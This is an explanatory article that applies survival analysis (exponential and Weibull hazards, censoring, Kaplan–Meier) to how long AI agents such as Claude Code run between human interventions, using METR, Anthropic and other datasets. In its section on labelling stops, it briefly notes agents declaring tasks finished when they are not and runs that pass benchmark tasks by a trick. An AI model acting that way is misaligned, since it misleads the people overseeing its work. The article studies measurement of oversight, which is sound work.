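# Does a constant failure rate describe how long AI agents run between human interventions?

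## The exponential law and what it assumes about an agent

In physics, the mean free path is the average distance a particle travels before it collides with something. For a molecule in air at ordinary pressure, it is about 65 nanometres. In the simplest case, the mean free path is enough to calculate the share of particles that get through any thickness of matter. The calculation uses the exponential law, which follows from the single assumption that a particle has the same chance of colliding in every unit of distance.

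AI agents can be described in the same way. An agent is an AI system, such as a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text), that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. A coding agent with a bug to fix might search the files, open one, change a function, run the tests, read the error message and try again. Each action is a step, usually one tool call or one output of the model. A run is one unbroken stretch of steps, from a start or a human input to the next stop. Some stops need nobody's attention. A stop is a required intervention if the work cannot continue correctly without a human. If we treat a required intervention as the agent's collision, then an agent also has a mean free path, measured in steps or minutes. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford has tried a law of this kind on agents' success at tasks, measuring task length by the time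 a human would need (*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, 2025). Whether the law holds depends on its assumptions, which the derivation makes explicit.

### From a beam of particles to a survival curve

Picture a beam that enters a material full of fixed targets. There are n targets per unit of volume, and each blocks an area σ, its cross-section. A slab of thickness dx and unit area holds n dx targets. If the slab is so thin that no target hides behind another, together they block a fraction nσ dx of it. A particle that has come as far as this slab therefore has a chance nσ dx of colliding inside it. Write h for nσ, and S(x) for the share of the beam still in flight at depth x. Over the next dx the beam loses a share h dx of whatever is left:

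S(x + dx) = S(x)(1 − h dx), and so dS/dx = −hS.

The whole beam is in flight at the surface, which makes S(0) = 1, and the solution is

S(x) = exp(−hx).

The chance that the first collision falls between x and x + dx is the chance of reaching x without a collision, exp(−hx), times the chance of colliding in the next dx, h dx. The average of x over this distribution is 1/h, so the mean free path is 1/(nσ). The University of Texas' *Mean Free Path* derives this for a molecule in a gas, and DoITPoMS's *Cross-Sections*, a University of Cambridge teaching page, does the same for neutrons in a solid. When the targets also move, as in a gas of identical molecules, collisions are √2 times as frequent, which shortens the mean free path, but the distribution is still exponential.

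Half of the particles have stopped by a distance of ln 2/h, the half-life, which is about 0.69 of the mean free path. Only 37% reach the mean, because a minority of very long flights pulls the average up.

The algebra also works if x is time or steps instead of distance. In that case, h is what statisticians call the hazard, the chance that a run stops in the next unit, given that it has lasted so far. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute, estimates the hazard in the thirteenth month of a product's life by dividing the number of units that fail in that month by the number still working when it began. For agents, the corresponding figure is the share of runs that stop at step 101 among those that completed step 100.

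Whether the hazard is constant can depend on the unit. A constant hazard per step is also a constant hazard per minute only if the agent works at a steady pace.

Steps come in whole numbers. If each step has the same chance p of stopping the run, the chance of getting through n steps is (1 − p)^n. This is the same exponential curve with h = −ln(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small.

If p = 1%, the mean run ends at step 100 and the median run at step 69. About 37% of runs get through 100 steps, 13% get through 200, and 5% get through 298. Nearly 10% stop within the first ten steps. Under the law, identical runs vary this widely, so when an agent stops at step 8 in one run and step 250 in another, the difference can be due to chance alone.

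The exponential law can still hold when an agent has many possible reasons to stop. Suppose the 1% combines a 0.6% chance at each step that the agent misreads what the user wants and a 0.4% chance that it lacks a permission it needs. The chance that neither happens is 0.994 × 0.996, so the combined hazard is 0.9976% per step, very nearly the sum of the two. In the continuous version the sum is exact, because exp(−h₁t) times exp(−h₂t) is exp(−(h₁ + h₂)t). NIST gives the rule as multiplying reliabilities and adding failure rates. The rule also covers hazards that change over time, provided the causes act independently and the run ends at the first failure.

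The reciprocals of mean free paths add. If the permission problem has a mean free path of 250 steps and the other causes of intervention have a combined one of 167, the agent's mean run is 100 steps. Removing the permission problem altogether lengthens it only to 167.

### No run is ever due to fail

Under the exponential law, a run that has lasted s units has probability S(s + t)/S(s) = exp(−ht) of lasting another t. This probability doesn't depend on s, which is called the memoryless property. With p = 1%, a run that has lasted 300 steps has an average of 100 still to come, the same as a run that has just begun. *Section 43–1 Collisions between molecules* (2026), a commentary on Richard Feynman's physics lectures, recounts that Feynman tried waiting for a bus as an illustration and then withdrew it. Buses keep to a timetable, at least to some extent, so one is more likely to arrive soon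 after a long wait, whereas a molecule's chance of colliding stays the same however long it has gone without a collision.

Only a constant hazard makes a run memoryless. A run that has lasted s units survives a further instant dt with probability 1 − h(s) dt. If the run is memoryless, this must equal the probability that a new run survives its first instant, 1 − h(0) dt, so h(s) = h(0) for every s. A constant hazard in turn implies the exponential distribution, which NIST's *Exponential* describes as the only distribution with a constant failure rate.

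A constant failure rate is a strong claim to make about an agent, because the rate could either fall or rise as a run goes on. A run that has reached step 300 may well be on an easy task, which would make it less likely to fail at the next step than a run that has just started. But it may also have accumulated half-finished changes and misleading notes that make it more likely to fail.

### The Weibull curve

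For a hazard that changes, the survival curve is S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the total hazard accumulated up to t. The simplest family that allows for change is the one which, according to IEEE's *Weibull distribution*, the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull introduced in a 1951 paper:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), with hazard h(t) = (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1).

The scale s is the length that 37% of runs reach, whatever the value of k. The shape k determines how the hazard changes during a run. The hazard falls if k is below 1, as with products whose defective units fail early, and rises if k is above 1, as with parts that wear out. At k = 1 the curve is the exponential again, with s as the mean free path. Fitting this one extra parameter shows in which direction a set of runs departs from the exponential law.

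A Weibull curve can describe a falling hazard, but it does not show why the hazard falls. A pool of tasks with different constant hazards also gives a falling hazard overall, even though the hazard within each run stays constant. A Weibull curve also cannot fit a hazard that first falls and later rises. NIST reports this "bathtub" pattern for most products, with a long flat stretch in the middle where the exponential law fits well.

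### Signatures that data can contradict

An average of 100 steps between interventions is not evidence that an agent has a constant hazard, because any set of finished runs has an average length. The exponential law further assumes that this average alone determines the whole distribution of run lengths.

If the failure rate is constant, the standard deviation of run lengths must equal their mean (in the example with whole steps, 99.5 against 100). The survival curve must be a straight line with slope −h on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the length must square the probability of survival. In Ord's illustration, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The lengths at which survival falls to different levels must also have fixed ratios. The 80% point is at ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32 of the 50% point, and the 99% point is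 at about 1/69 of it. With p = 1%, survival is 50% at 69 steps, 80% at 22 steps and 99% at one step.

The table sets these values beside those of two Weibull curves, one with a falling and one with a rising hazard.

| Signature | k = 0.5 (falling hazard) | k = 1 (exponential law) | k = 2 (rising hazard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation divided by mean | 2.24 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Survival at twice the half-life | 38% | 25% | 6% |
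| 80% point as a share of the 50% point | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 99% point as a share of the 50% point | 1/4,757 | 1/69 | 1/8.3 |

The last row matters most to anyone who wants to leave an agent unattended. If half of an agent's runs last at least ten hours, the exponential law implies that 99% of them last at least 8.7 minutes. With the same half-life, that figure falls to under 8 seconds if k = 0.5 and rises to 72 minutes if k = 2.

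This part of the curve is also the hardest to observe. NIST notes that the precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures and hardly at all on the number of units tested, so five failures among ten units give a more precise estimate than two among a thousand. Reliable stretches of work produce few failures, so in practice people extrapolate from the middle of the curve, and the accuracy of the result depends on whether they assumed the right shape.

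### What the law needs from an agent

A beam in a uniform slab satisfies the conditions of the derivation almost by construction. For an agent, each of them is a factual claim that might be false:

1. The hazard is the same at every step of a task. Opening a file and redesigning a database carry the same risk, and so do step 10 and step 90.
2. The hazard is the same in every task. Otherwise the easy tasks make up more and more of the surviving runs, and the pooled curve has a thicker tail than an exponential.
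3. Earlier errors have no influence on later ones. A wrong note at step 12 does not make step 40 any riskier.
4. The first error ends the run. The agent neither repairs its mistakes nor works on for an hour before anybody notices them.
5. A stop means failure. An agent that stops because it has finished resembles a particle that leaves the far side of the slab: it has had no collision, and its path shows only that the free path was at least that long.

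Engineers make similar assumptions about machines. NIST's series model, which calculates a system's reliability from that of its components, assumes that each component works or fails independently of the others, at least until the first failure, and that the first failure brings down the whole system. The second assumption doesn't hold for a machine with spare components or an agent that catches its own mistakes. The two assumptions are connected, because an error can affect later steps only if the agent continues after making it, as agents often do.

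Treating each run as a new particle also assumes that every human intervention leaves the agent as good as new. A repair can leave a system as good as new, better or worse, so NIST uses a separate measure for repaired systems, the rate of occurrence of failures. It reserves the term "hazard rate" for the first failures of systems that nobody repairs.

Steps of uneven difficulty and steps that depend on one another violate the exponential law's assumptions in different ways, but they are easy to confuse because both can bend the survival curve in the same direction.

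If steps are independent but differ in their chance of failure, survival is still a product, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), with unequal factors. A task of 100 steps that each fail 1% of the time succeeds in about 37% of attempts, and so does a task with 99 steps that never fail and one that fails 63% of the time. The first task's survival curve declines smoothly, while the second's is flat except for one sharp drop. But if difficulty varies at random from step to step, with no tendency for hard steps to cluster in certain tasks or at certain positions, then survival averaged over many tasks is exactly (1 − p)^n, where p is now the average chance of failure per step. An exponential curve in pooled data therefore doesn't prove that the steps are alike.

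When steps depend on each other, multiplying their separate success rates no longer gives the chance of completing a run, because the chance of failing at a step varies with what happened before it. For example, an agent might face steps of equal difficulty, with a 1% chance of stopping at each step while its run is free of flaws. Each step it gets through without stopping then has a 2% chance of leaving a flaw, such as a false assumption in the agent's notes, which raises the chance of stopping to 5% at every later step. Among the surviving runs, the hazard rises from 1% towards about 3%, even though the steps don't get harder. A survival curve alone cannot distinguish this from tasks that get harder towards the end.

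Repeated runs of one task can show whether failures come from a hard step or from earlier errors. If the step itself is hard, failures cluster there whatever the agent did before. If earlier errors cause the failures, the same step fails more often in runs that already contain a flaw. The difference affects where to place human checks, because a check just before a hard step is of little use against a false assumption that entered the notes fifty steps earlier.

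## What counts as a stop, and how the interval is estimated

Measuring an agent's average time between human interventions requires first deciding which of its stops count as interventions. NIST leaves the definition of a failure to the engineer and the customer, and for a fuel pump the choice is usually easy. The choice is harder for an agent because its run can end in at least six ways, and some of them don't indicate whether it needed a human.

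| How the run ends | Is it a required intervention? |
|---|---|
| The agent finishes the task | No, if the result is right |
| The agent asks a question | Yes, if it cannot continue correctly without the answer |
| The agent needs a permission | Yes, if only a human can give it |
| A human interrupts | Yes, if the agent was going wrong; no, if the human changed plans |
| The budget of time, money or tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) runs out | No |
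| Somebody notices an error later | Yes, dated to the step where the work went wrong |

A run that ends for another reason before it requires human intervention is censored, so its length is only a minimum for the time to intervention.

The labels need checking, because an agent can declare a task finished when it isn't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which reports the nonprofit evaluator's measurements of AI agents, describes two relevant checks. Reviewers look for runs that passed by using a trick instead of doing the task, and check whether the agent had enough tokens. Interruptions are harder to classify. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may stop a run because Claude misunderstood the request or because the user thought of something better, and a list of stop times doesn't show which.

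When someone notices an error only later, the exact time it occurred is unknown. If the tests passed at step 60 and a reviewer finds a mistake after step 200, the agent made it between steps 61 and 200. NIST calls this interval data. Recording the failure at step 200 overstates how long the agent worked correctly.

### Causes that compete

NIST's method estimates the hazard of a single cause of intervention by treating a stop from any other cause as censoring at the moment it happens. Suppose that in 1,000 steps an agent needs permission six times, has to ask a question three times and makes one error that a human must fix. The three hazards are 0.6%, 0.3% and 0.1% per step, which add up to the total hazard of 1%.

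Hazards counted this way always add up to the total hazard, because every stop has one cause. Predicting what would happen if one cause disappeared also requires the causes to be independent. NIST compares them to runners in a race who may not look at one another. In agent runs, the causes often aren't independent. A well-behaved agent asks a question when it is unsure, so its questions end the runs most likely to go wrong. If its developers trained it to stop asking, the error rate would probably rise above 0.1%, and the mean free path would be shorter than the sum of the remaining hazards suggests. Removing user interruptions would have a similar effect if users interrupt because a run looks bad. A fixed limit of 200 steps is harmless by comparison, because it cuts off good and bad runs alike.

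### Steps, minutes and human time

The three measures of an agent's work are the steps it takes, the minutes that pass, and human time, which is how long a skilled person would need for the task.

If an agent has a 1% chance of stopping at every step, its hazard per minute depends on its pace. While it reads files at six steps a minute, the hazard is about 6% per minute. While it waits five minutes for a test suite to finish, which is a single step, the hazard is 0.2% per minute. These differences roughly average out over long stretches if fast and slow steps are mixed evenly throughout the run. But if the agent slows down as its task grows, so that the nth step takes n times as long as the first, the time needed for n steps grows roughly as n², and the number of steps completed by time t grows roughly as √t. The survival curve exp(−hn), where h is the hazard per step, then becomes exp(−c√t),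 where c is a constant. This is a Weibull curve with shape parameter k = 0.5, so the hazard per minute falls as the run goes on, even though the chance of stopping at each step stays the same.

Elapsed time also depends on the computers that run the model. METR doesn't report how long agents take to complete its tasks, because that time varies greatly with the company serving the model and the agent's exact setup. If the company doubles the model's speed, the mean free path in minutes halves, while the mean free path in steps stays the same. But steps differ in how much work they cover. One agent may write a program in a single step where another needs ten, so a lower hazard per step doesn't mean the second agent is more reliable.

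METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, in human time, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. The prediction comes from a curve fitted to the model's results on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and METR rejects the common reading that an agent with a two-hour horizon can work alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, often writing code in one go and having less to look up. An agent with a two-hour horizon might therefore finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes.

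A long run isn't the same as a long task either. If an agent solves a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row, METR counts a one-hour task done a thousand times, even if the run lasts for days. METR estimates the time horizon from whether each attempt succeeded, not from when a failed attempt went wrong or whether a human could have rescued it with one sentence.

In a January 2026 METR note, one of the researchers behind the measure describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. The researcher also cautions that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more human work. Doubling the interval between interventions may then save much less than half of the supervisor's time. The same caution applies to mean free paths.

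### The estimator

Once the events and the clock are settled, the estimate itself is simple. Under the exponential law, a run that stops for an intervention at time t contributes h exp(−ht) to the likelihood, the probability of the data for a given hazard. A censored run contributes exp(−ht), the probability of lasting at least that long. For r interventions in a total working time T, the product over all runs is

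L(h) = h^r exp(−hT),

which is largest at h = r/T. The estimated mean free path is therefore T/r, the total working time divided by the number of interventions. The censored runs add to T but not to r.

The estimator divides the total running time of all runs by the number of interventions. Suppose ten runs add up to 200 minutes. Four of them needed a human, after 6, 11, 14 and 21 minutes, and the other six finished their tasks after a combined 148 minutes. The estimator gives 200/4 = 50 minutes. Only the four runs that needed a human have a known interval, but averaging those alone gives 13 minutes because it leaves out the 148 minutes that the other six ran without an intervention.

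More data wouldn't remove the bias. If every task takes 25 minutes and the true mean free path is 50 minutes, the average over interrupted runs approaches 11.5 minutes as runs accumulate, because no intervention can come later than minute 25. If the mean free path then rises tenfold to 500 minutes, this average rises only to 12.4 minutes, which would hide most of the agent's improvement from anyone tracking it.

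A similar choice affects estimates of how long tasks take people. For most of its tasks, METR bases the estimate on the times of people who completed the task. According to METR's note, treating a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes longer than X hours would increase the measured task lengths. METR left these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. That caution is reasonable because censoring is harmless only when it is unrelated to how long the task would have taken.

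### How much four interventions can tell

An estimate of the mean free path from four interventions is imprecise. For four failures, NIST's table gives multipliers of 0.3906 and 3.6702 for the bounds of a 95% confidence interval, so an estimate of 50 minutes has an interval of roughly 20 to 183 minutes.

The interval excludes any mean time between interventions that would make four in 200 minutes surprisingly many or few. If the true mean were 19.5 minutes, the lower end, 200 minutes of work would bring about ten interventions on average, and the chance of four or fewer would be 2.5%. If it were 183.5 minutes, the upper end, the average would be 1.1, and the chance of four or more would be 2.5%. With 100 interventions in 5,000 minutes, the estimate would still be 50 minutes, but the interval would narrow to between 41 and 61 minutes.

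The calculation assumes the exponential law, which treats interventions as independent. If three of the four interventions came from one badly written request, they are closer to one observation than to three, and the interval is too narrow. One way to allow for this is to draw whole tasks at random from the data, with replacement, and recalculate the estimate, repeating the process many times. This is a form of bootstrapping, the family of methods METR uses to obtain the error bars on its time horizons.

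When there have been no interventions, T/r is undefined, but the data still limit the hazard. An agent with a hazard of p per step gets through 300 steps without an intervention with probability (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. After 300 such steps, a hazard of up to about 1% per step is therefore compatible with the data at the 95% level. The mean free path could be as short as about 100 steps, and the data set no upper limit on it. Lowering the limit on the hazard to 0.1% would take about 3,000 steps without an intervention.

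METR's note gives a similar figure for benchmarks, estimating that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths to measure the length of task at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. Diversity matters as much as the number of tasks, because watching an agent rename variables for 300 steps reveals little about its hazard when it migrates a database. The tasks must also be nearly free of faults, since a benchmark with 2% of its tasks broken would give every model a 99% horizon of zero.

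### Testing the law on a log

The estimator gives the same answer for 200 one-minute runs with four interventions as for a few long runs with the same total running time and number of interventions, although the short runs provide no information about the failure rate at minute 50. To test whether the failure rate is constant, an analyst needs the length of each run and the reason it ended, and preferably also the task and the agent version.

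Analysts usually start with the Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates survival without assuming any shape. At each intervention, they multiply the current estimate by the fraction of ongoing runs that continue past that time. Censored runs count as ongoing until they leave. In NIST's example, 20 units are tested and six fail, at 10, 32, 56, 98, 122 and 181 hours. Engineers remove one working unit each at 50, 100, 125 and 150 hours, and the other ten are still working at 200 hours. The estimate after two failures is 19/20 × 18/19. The removal at hour 50 leaves 17 units on test before the third failure, so the next factor is 16/17. After the last failure, at hour 181, the estimate is 67%.

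The 20 units worked for 2,924 hours in total and had six failures, which gives a mean of 487 hours per failure. Under the exponential law, which assumes a constant hazard, survival would be 82% at 98 hours and 69% at 181 hours. The Kaplan–Meier estimates are 79% and 67%. Differences of this size are not evidence against the law, but with only six failures, a sizeable departure from it could easily go unnoticed.

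The hazard can also be estimated directly, by splitting runs into blocks of steps and dividing the number of stops in each block by the number of steps agents took in it. If the hazard is constant, these estimates should differ only by chance. The late blocks are the most interesting, but their estimates are the least precise because few runs reach them. Of 1,000 runs with a constant hazard of 1% per step, about 395 stop in the first 50 steps, but only 81 reach step 250, and about 32 of these stop in the next 50. The estimate for that last block has a random error of almost a fifth of its value, so a rise in the hazard from 1% to 1.2% would be hard to detect.

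A Weibull fit uses all the runs at once. If the curve is Weibull, −ln S plotted against t on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope k. The analyst can estimate k and the scale together, then compare the fit with that of the best exponential. In a large sample where the true k is 1, twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods exceeds 3.84 5% of the time. Even a good fit is a poor basis for extrapolating to the early end of the curve, because NIST warns that several flexible distributions may fit a small set of failures equally well but differ there by orders of magnitude.

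The most flexible of these tests is discrete-time hazard regression. Each step of each run becomes one row of data, marked 1 if the run stopped there and 0 if it went on, and the analyst fits

ln[h/(1 − h)] = α_t + βX.

Here X describes the run, for instance its model, task type or instructions, and α_t is a separate baseline for every step number t. If the hazard is constant for runs of the same kind, all the α_t are equal. We can therefore compare the α_t to test whether the hazard changes during a run, after allowing for recorded differences between runs. Unrecorded differences, such as the difficulty of each task, can still make the baseline fall, which is why repeated runs of the same task are useful.

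### An experiment with 84,540 runs

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) applied Kaplan–Meier curves and this kind of regression to agents under controlled conditions. They adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one treat immediately or wait to get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent chose to wait or to eat its marshmallow, and eating ended the run. The event was the decision to eat, and runs in which the agent never ate were censored at step 20.

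The experiment covered eight language models and 64 conditions. Each agent was either alone or able to see what other agents did. Its instructions gave it the persona of a child, an adult or a senior, or no age, and one of four attitudes to marshmallows, from craving to none. It also had a tool for asking itself questions, which it was either allowed or required to use.

Of the runs, 6.2% ended at the first step and 17.6% ended at some point. The hazard was far from constant. If 6.2% of the remaining runs had ended at each step, only 28% would have lasted all 20 steps, but 82% did. The average hazard over the last 19 steps was about 0.7% per step, about a ninth of the hazard at the first step.

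Pooling conditions with very different hazards explains part of the drop. The odds of stopping at a given step were 8.65 times as high for a child persona as for an adult, and 5.6 times as high for a senior. Agents without an attitude to marshmallows had about a quarter of the odds of those told to crave them. Compulsory self-questioning raised the odds by 10%, and the presence of other agents made no detectable difference. When the researchers removed the personas, the early spike shrank and the hazard became flatter. The shape of the curve depended heavily on the agents' instructions, so a study that used only one set could have reached a different conclusion about the same models.

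The models also differed, and Bogdanov and colleagues sort them into three groups. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 stopped mostly at the beginning. The hazard for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small peaked early and rose again over the last six steps, which no Weibull curve can reproduce.

The flat group provides very weak support for the exponential law. GPT-4o-mini produced only 15 stops that the researchers could classify by the agent's stated reason, too few to show whether a hazard is flat over 20 steps. The grouping also changes between analyses, with Qwen3-235B among the near-flat models in one and the early-spike models in another. The regression gives all eight models the same baseline α_t, although their hazards rise and fall at different steps, so its odds ratios are averages over quite different curves.

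Eating a marshmallow is a choice to stop, which has little in common with an agent needing a human to rescue its work. The researchers present the task as a controlled stress test, not a stand-in for deployment. It involves no open-ended tool use, no need to change plans and no growing body of work that could contain earlier mistakes. The results show how to detect a changing hazard and that similar agents can have hazards of different shapes, but they give no estimate of how the hazard changes in a coding agent.

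Wrong answers are closer to the failures that matter in agent work. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, studied them in 36,951 conversation turns from nine models. In each conversation, the model first answered a question correctly. It then received up to eight follow-ups meant to make it change its answer, for example through misleading claims or appeals to experts. They treated the first wrong answer as the event and censored a conversation after the eighth follow-up if it had no wrong answer.

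Li and colleagues conclude that the risk of failure, or hazard, was not constant. Their Weibull models predicted survival with about half the error of Cox models, which assume that each influence multiplies the hazard by the same factor throughout. This comparison doesn't show that the hazard changed, because a Cox model lets the underlying hazard take any shape, and the comparison included no exponential model, which would have assumed a constant hazard. A more direct finding is that the effect of an abrupt change between one user message and the next varied over the conversation.

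They also found that conversations with high total drift were less likely to fail, and suggest that the models adapt. But this result may at least partly reflect how long the conversations lasted. Total drift can only grow as a conversation continues, and the Weibull models used summaries of drift over each conversation, so longer conversations had more time to accumulate it. The same mistake is easy to make with agent logs, where runs with many tool calls will appear to survive longer because only a run that survives can make many tool calls. To avoid it, the analyst has to predict each step's hazard only from what happened before that step.

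## How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions between people and AI agents, but its run lengths all come from interactive sessions of Claude Code. Anthropic can follow these sessions, which are mostly about software, from beginning to end. The study also covers agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models through its API. Anthropic cannot link these agents' separate requests into sessions, so it analysed 998,481 tool calls one at a time. It estimated that a human took some part in 73% of them, but could not tell how long any agent had been running.

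Anthropic measures these runs in turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes, Claude asks a question or the user interrupts it.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and for several months it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then declined somewhat, and Anthropic puts it at about 42 minutes when comparing turn lengths with METR's time horizons. According to the newsletter Latent Space, the 99.9th percentile recovered with the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

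The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that each release should have produced a jump if better models were the only cause, so it also credits growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product. It offers two possible reasons for the decline: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have gone back from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. These explanations are plausible, but a few heavy users with unusual projects could also account for much of the change. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical session has about four turns, so one turn in a thousand is roughly one in 250 sessions.

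From August to December 2025, the average number of interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If sessions contained the same amount of work throughout, the average interval between interventions grew by 64%, or by less if sessions became shorter.

### Testing the law on two percentiles

Under the exponential law, the 99.9th percentile should be about 10 times the median (ln 1000/ln 2 = 9.97), or 7.5 minutes for a median of 45 seconds. The observed value is 42 to 45 minutes, about six times as long. The chance that a turn lasts at least 45 minutes would be 1 in 2^60, or about one in a billion billion. The median would have to be about 4.5 minutes for the law to fit, so uncertainty about the median makes little difference.

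On a Weibull curve, the ratio of the 99.9th percentile to the median is 9.97^(1/k), and k = 1 gives the exponential law. The observed ratio is 42 minutes to 45 seconds, or 56, so k = ln 9.97/ln 56 = 0.57. With that k, the rate of stopping falls steeply as a turn goes on. In late September, when the 99.9th percentile was still under 25 minutes, k was about 0.66 or higher, so turn lengths moved further from the exponential law over the following months.

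Two percentiles are enough to rule out a single constant hazard for all turns, but they don't establish the shape of the curve. A Weibull curve has two parameters, so it can pass through any two percentiles. A mixture of two groups of turns, each with a constant hazard, fits equally well. If 99% of turns have a mean length of 64 seconds and the other 1% have a mean of 20 minutes, the median is 45 seconds and the 99.9th percentile is 46 minutes. The 99th percentile would distinguish the two curves, because it is 21 minutes on the Weibull curve and 6 minutes on the mixture. Some mixing is likely, since the turns come from many users, tasks and models.

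A more basic problem is that the test also counts turns that end without an intervention. Most turns end because Claude considers the task done, so their length depends heavily on how much work people ask for at a time. If most requests are for small changes and a few are for whole applications, turn lengths will vary enormously even if Claude is equally likely to need help in every minute. The percentiles therefore contradict a constant overall rate of stopping, but the rate at which Claude needs help could still be constant if completed turns are treated as censored runs, meaning runs that ended before Claude needed help.

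### Data with more percentiles

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected the logs of 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between September 2025 and June 2026. They timed each request from the user's input to the agent's final response, which is nearly the same as a turn. The median was 38 seconds, the 90th percentile 6.4 minutes and the 99th percentile 43.9 minutes. The mean was 4.3 minutes, whereas an exponential distribution with the same median would have a mean of 55 seconds. The longest tenth of requests must have taken up at least a third of all working time.

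These percentiles also show how quickly the hazard fell. In the first 38 seconds, requests ended at an average rate of 1.09 per minute of work. Among those still running, the rate fell to 0.28 per minute from 38 seconds to 6.4 minutes, and to 0.06 from 6.4 to 43.9 minutes. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, has similar results for a larger set of logs, with a median of 26 seconds, a mean of 3.7 minutes and a 99th percentile of 37.1 minutes.

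Some of the long requests consist mostly of waiting. Zhu and colleagues found that only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but these calls took 85% of the time spent on tools. That time included waits for users to answer questions the agent asked through a tool. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code use in spring 2026, describes an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Such waits lower the rate of stopping per minute without making the agent more reliable.

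Counting tool calls instead of minutes excludes time spent waiting. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, requests averaged 10.8 tool calls. If the agent were equally likely to stop after every call, the median would be 7 calls and the 99th percentile 52. The actual median was 2 and the 99th percentile was 113. A constant failure rate fits tool calls better than minutes, but the mismatch is still large.

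The departure from a constant hazard persists among turns that are already long. Jellyfish Research reports a 95th percentile turn length of 8 minutes, a 99th of 27 and a 99.9th of 94, including idle time. If the hazard were constant after the eighth minute, turn length would rise by the same amount each time the share of turns still running fell by the same factor, and the 99.9th percentile would be about 54 minutes.

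Mixing different models doesn't fully explain the long tail either. The makers of the code editor Zed published turn times for a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in their own agent. Over three weeks in March 2026, the median rose from 47 to 55 seconds and the 90th percentile from 294 to 425 seconds. The 90th percentile was six to eight times the median, compared with 3.3 times under the exponential law. They don't know whether the slowdown came from busier servers, the way the model handles long inputs or something else.

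*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Between January and September 2026, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. The table compares the four datasets with a usable median. The last column gives the shape parameter of the Weibull curve that passes through the median and the upper percentile.

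| Data | Median | Upper percentile | Exponential prediction | Observed | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 45 s | 99.9th | 7.5 min | 42–45 min | 0.56–0.57 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 38 s | 99th | 4.2 min | 43.9 min | 0.45 |
| Zed, late March | 55 s | 90th | 3.0 min | 7.1 min | 0.58 |
| Baumann and colleagues | 20 s | 99.9th | 3.3 min | 55 min | 0.45 |

The values of k are all well below 1, but a single Weibull curve doesn't describe the data. In Zhu and colleagues' data, k is 0.52 between the median and the 90th percentile and 0.36 between the 90th and the 99th. In SWE-chat, the 90th percentile is under 90 seconds, not far from the 66 seconds that the exponential law predicts, so most of the departure from it is in the longest tenth of turns. Predictions of other percentiles from Anthropic's k of 0.57 could therefore be far off.

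### Who ends a turn

Users interrupt Claude more often as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February study, people with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users around 9%. Experienced users also approved fewer actions one by one. Claude Code required approval for each action by default at the time, but users could turn on full auto-approval. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions in over 40%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check actions in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

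However, individual users may not have changed their habits. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

Claude also asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increase faster with complexity than users' interruptions do. The hazard may depend on the task, but complex tasks probably also take longer, and a constant rate of questions per minute would produce twice as many questions in a task that takes twice as long.

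To find out why turns stop, Anthropic had Claude analyse 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns and group the reasons. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was too slow, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
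| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only some of these stops are required interventions. Claude may be unable to continue without a password, but when it stops to ask which of two workable approaches to take, it could often have chosen by itself. A user who takes over to test the program by hand may not have seen anything go wrong.

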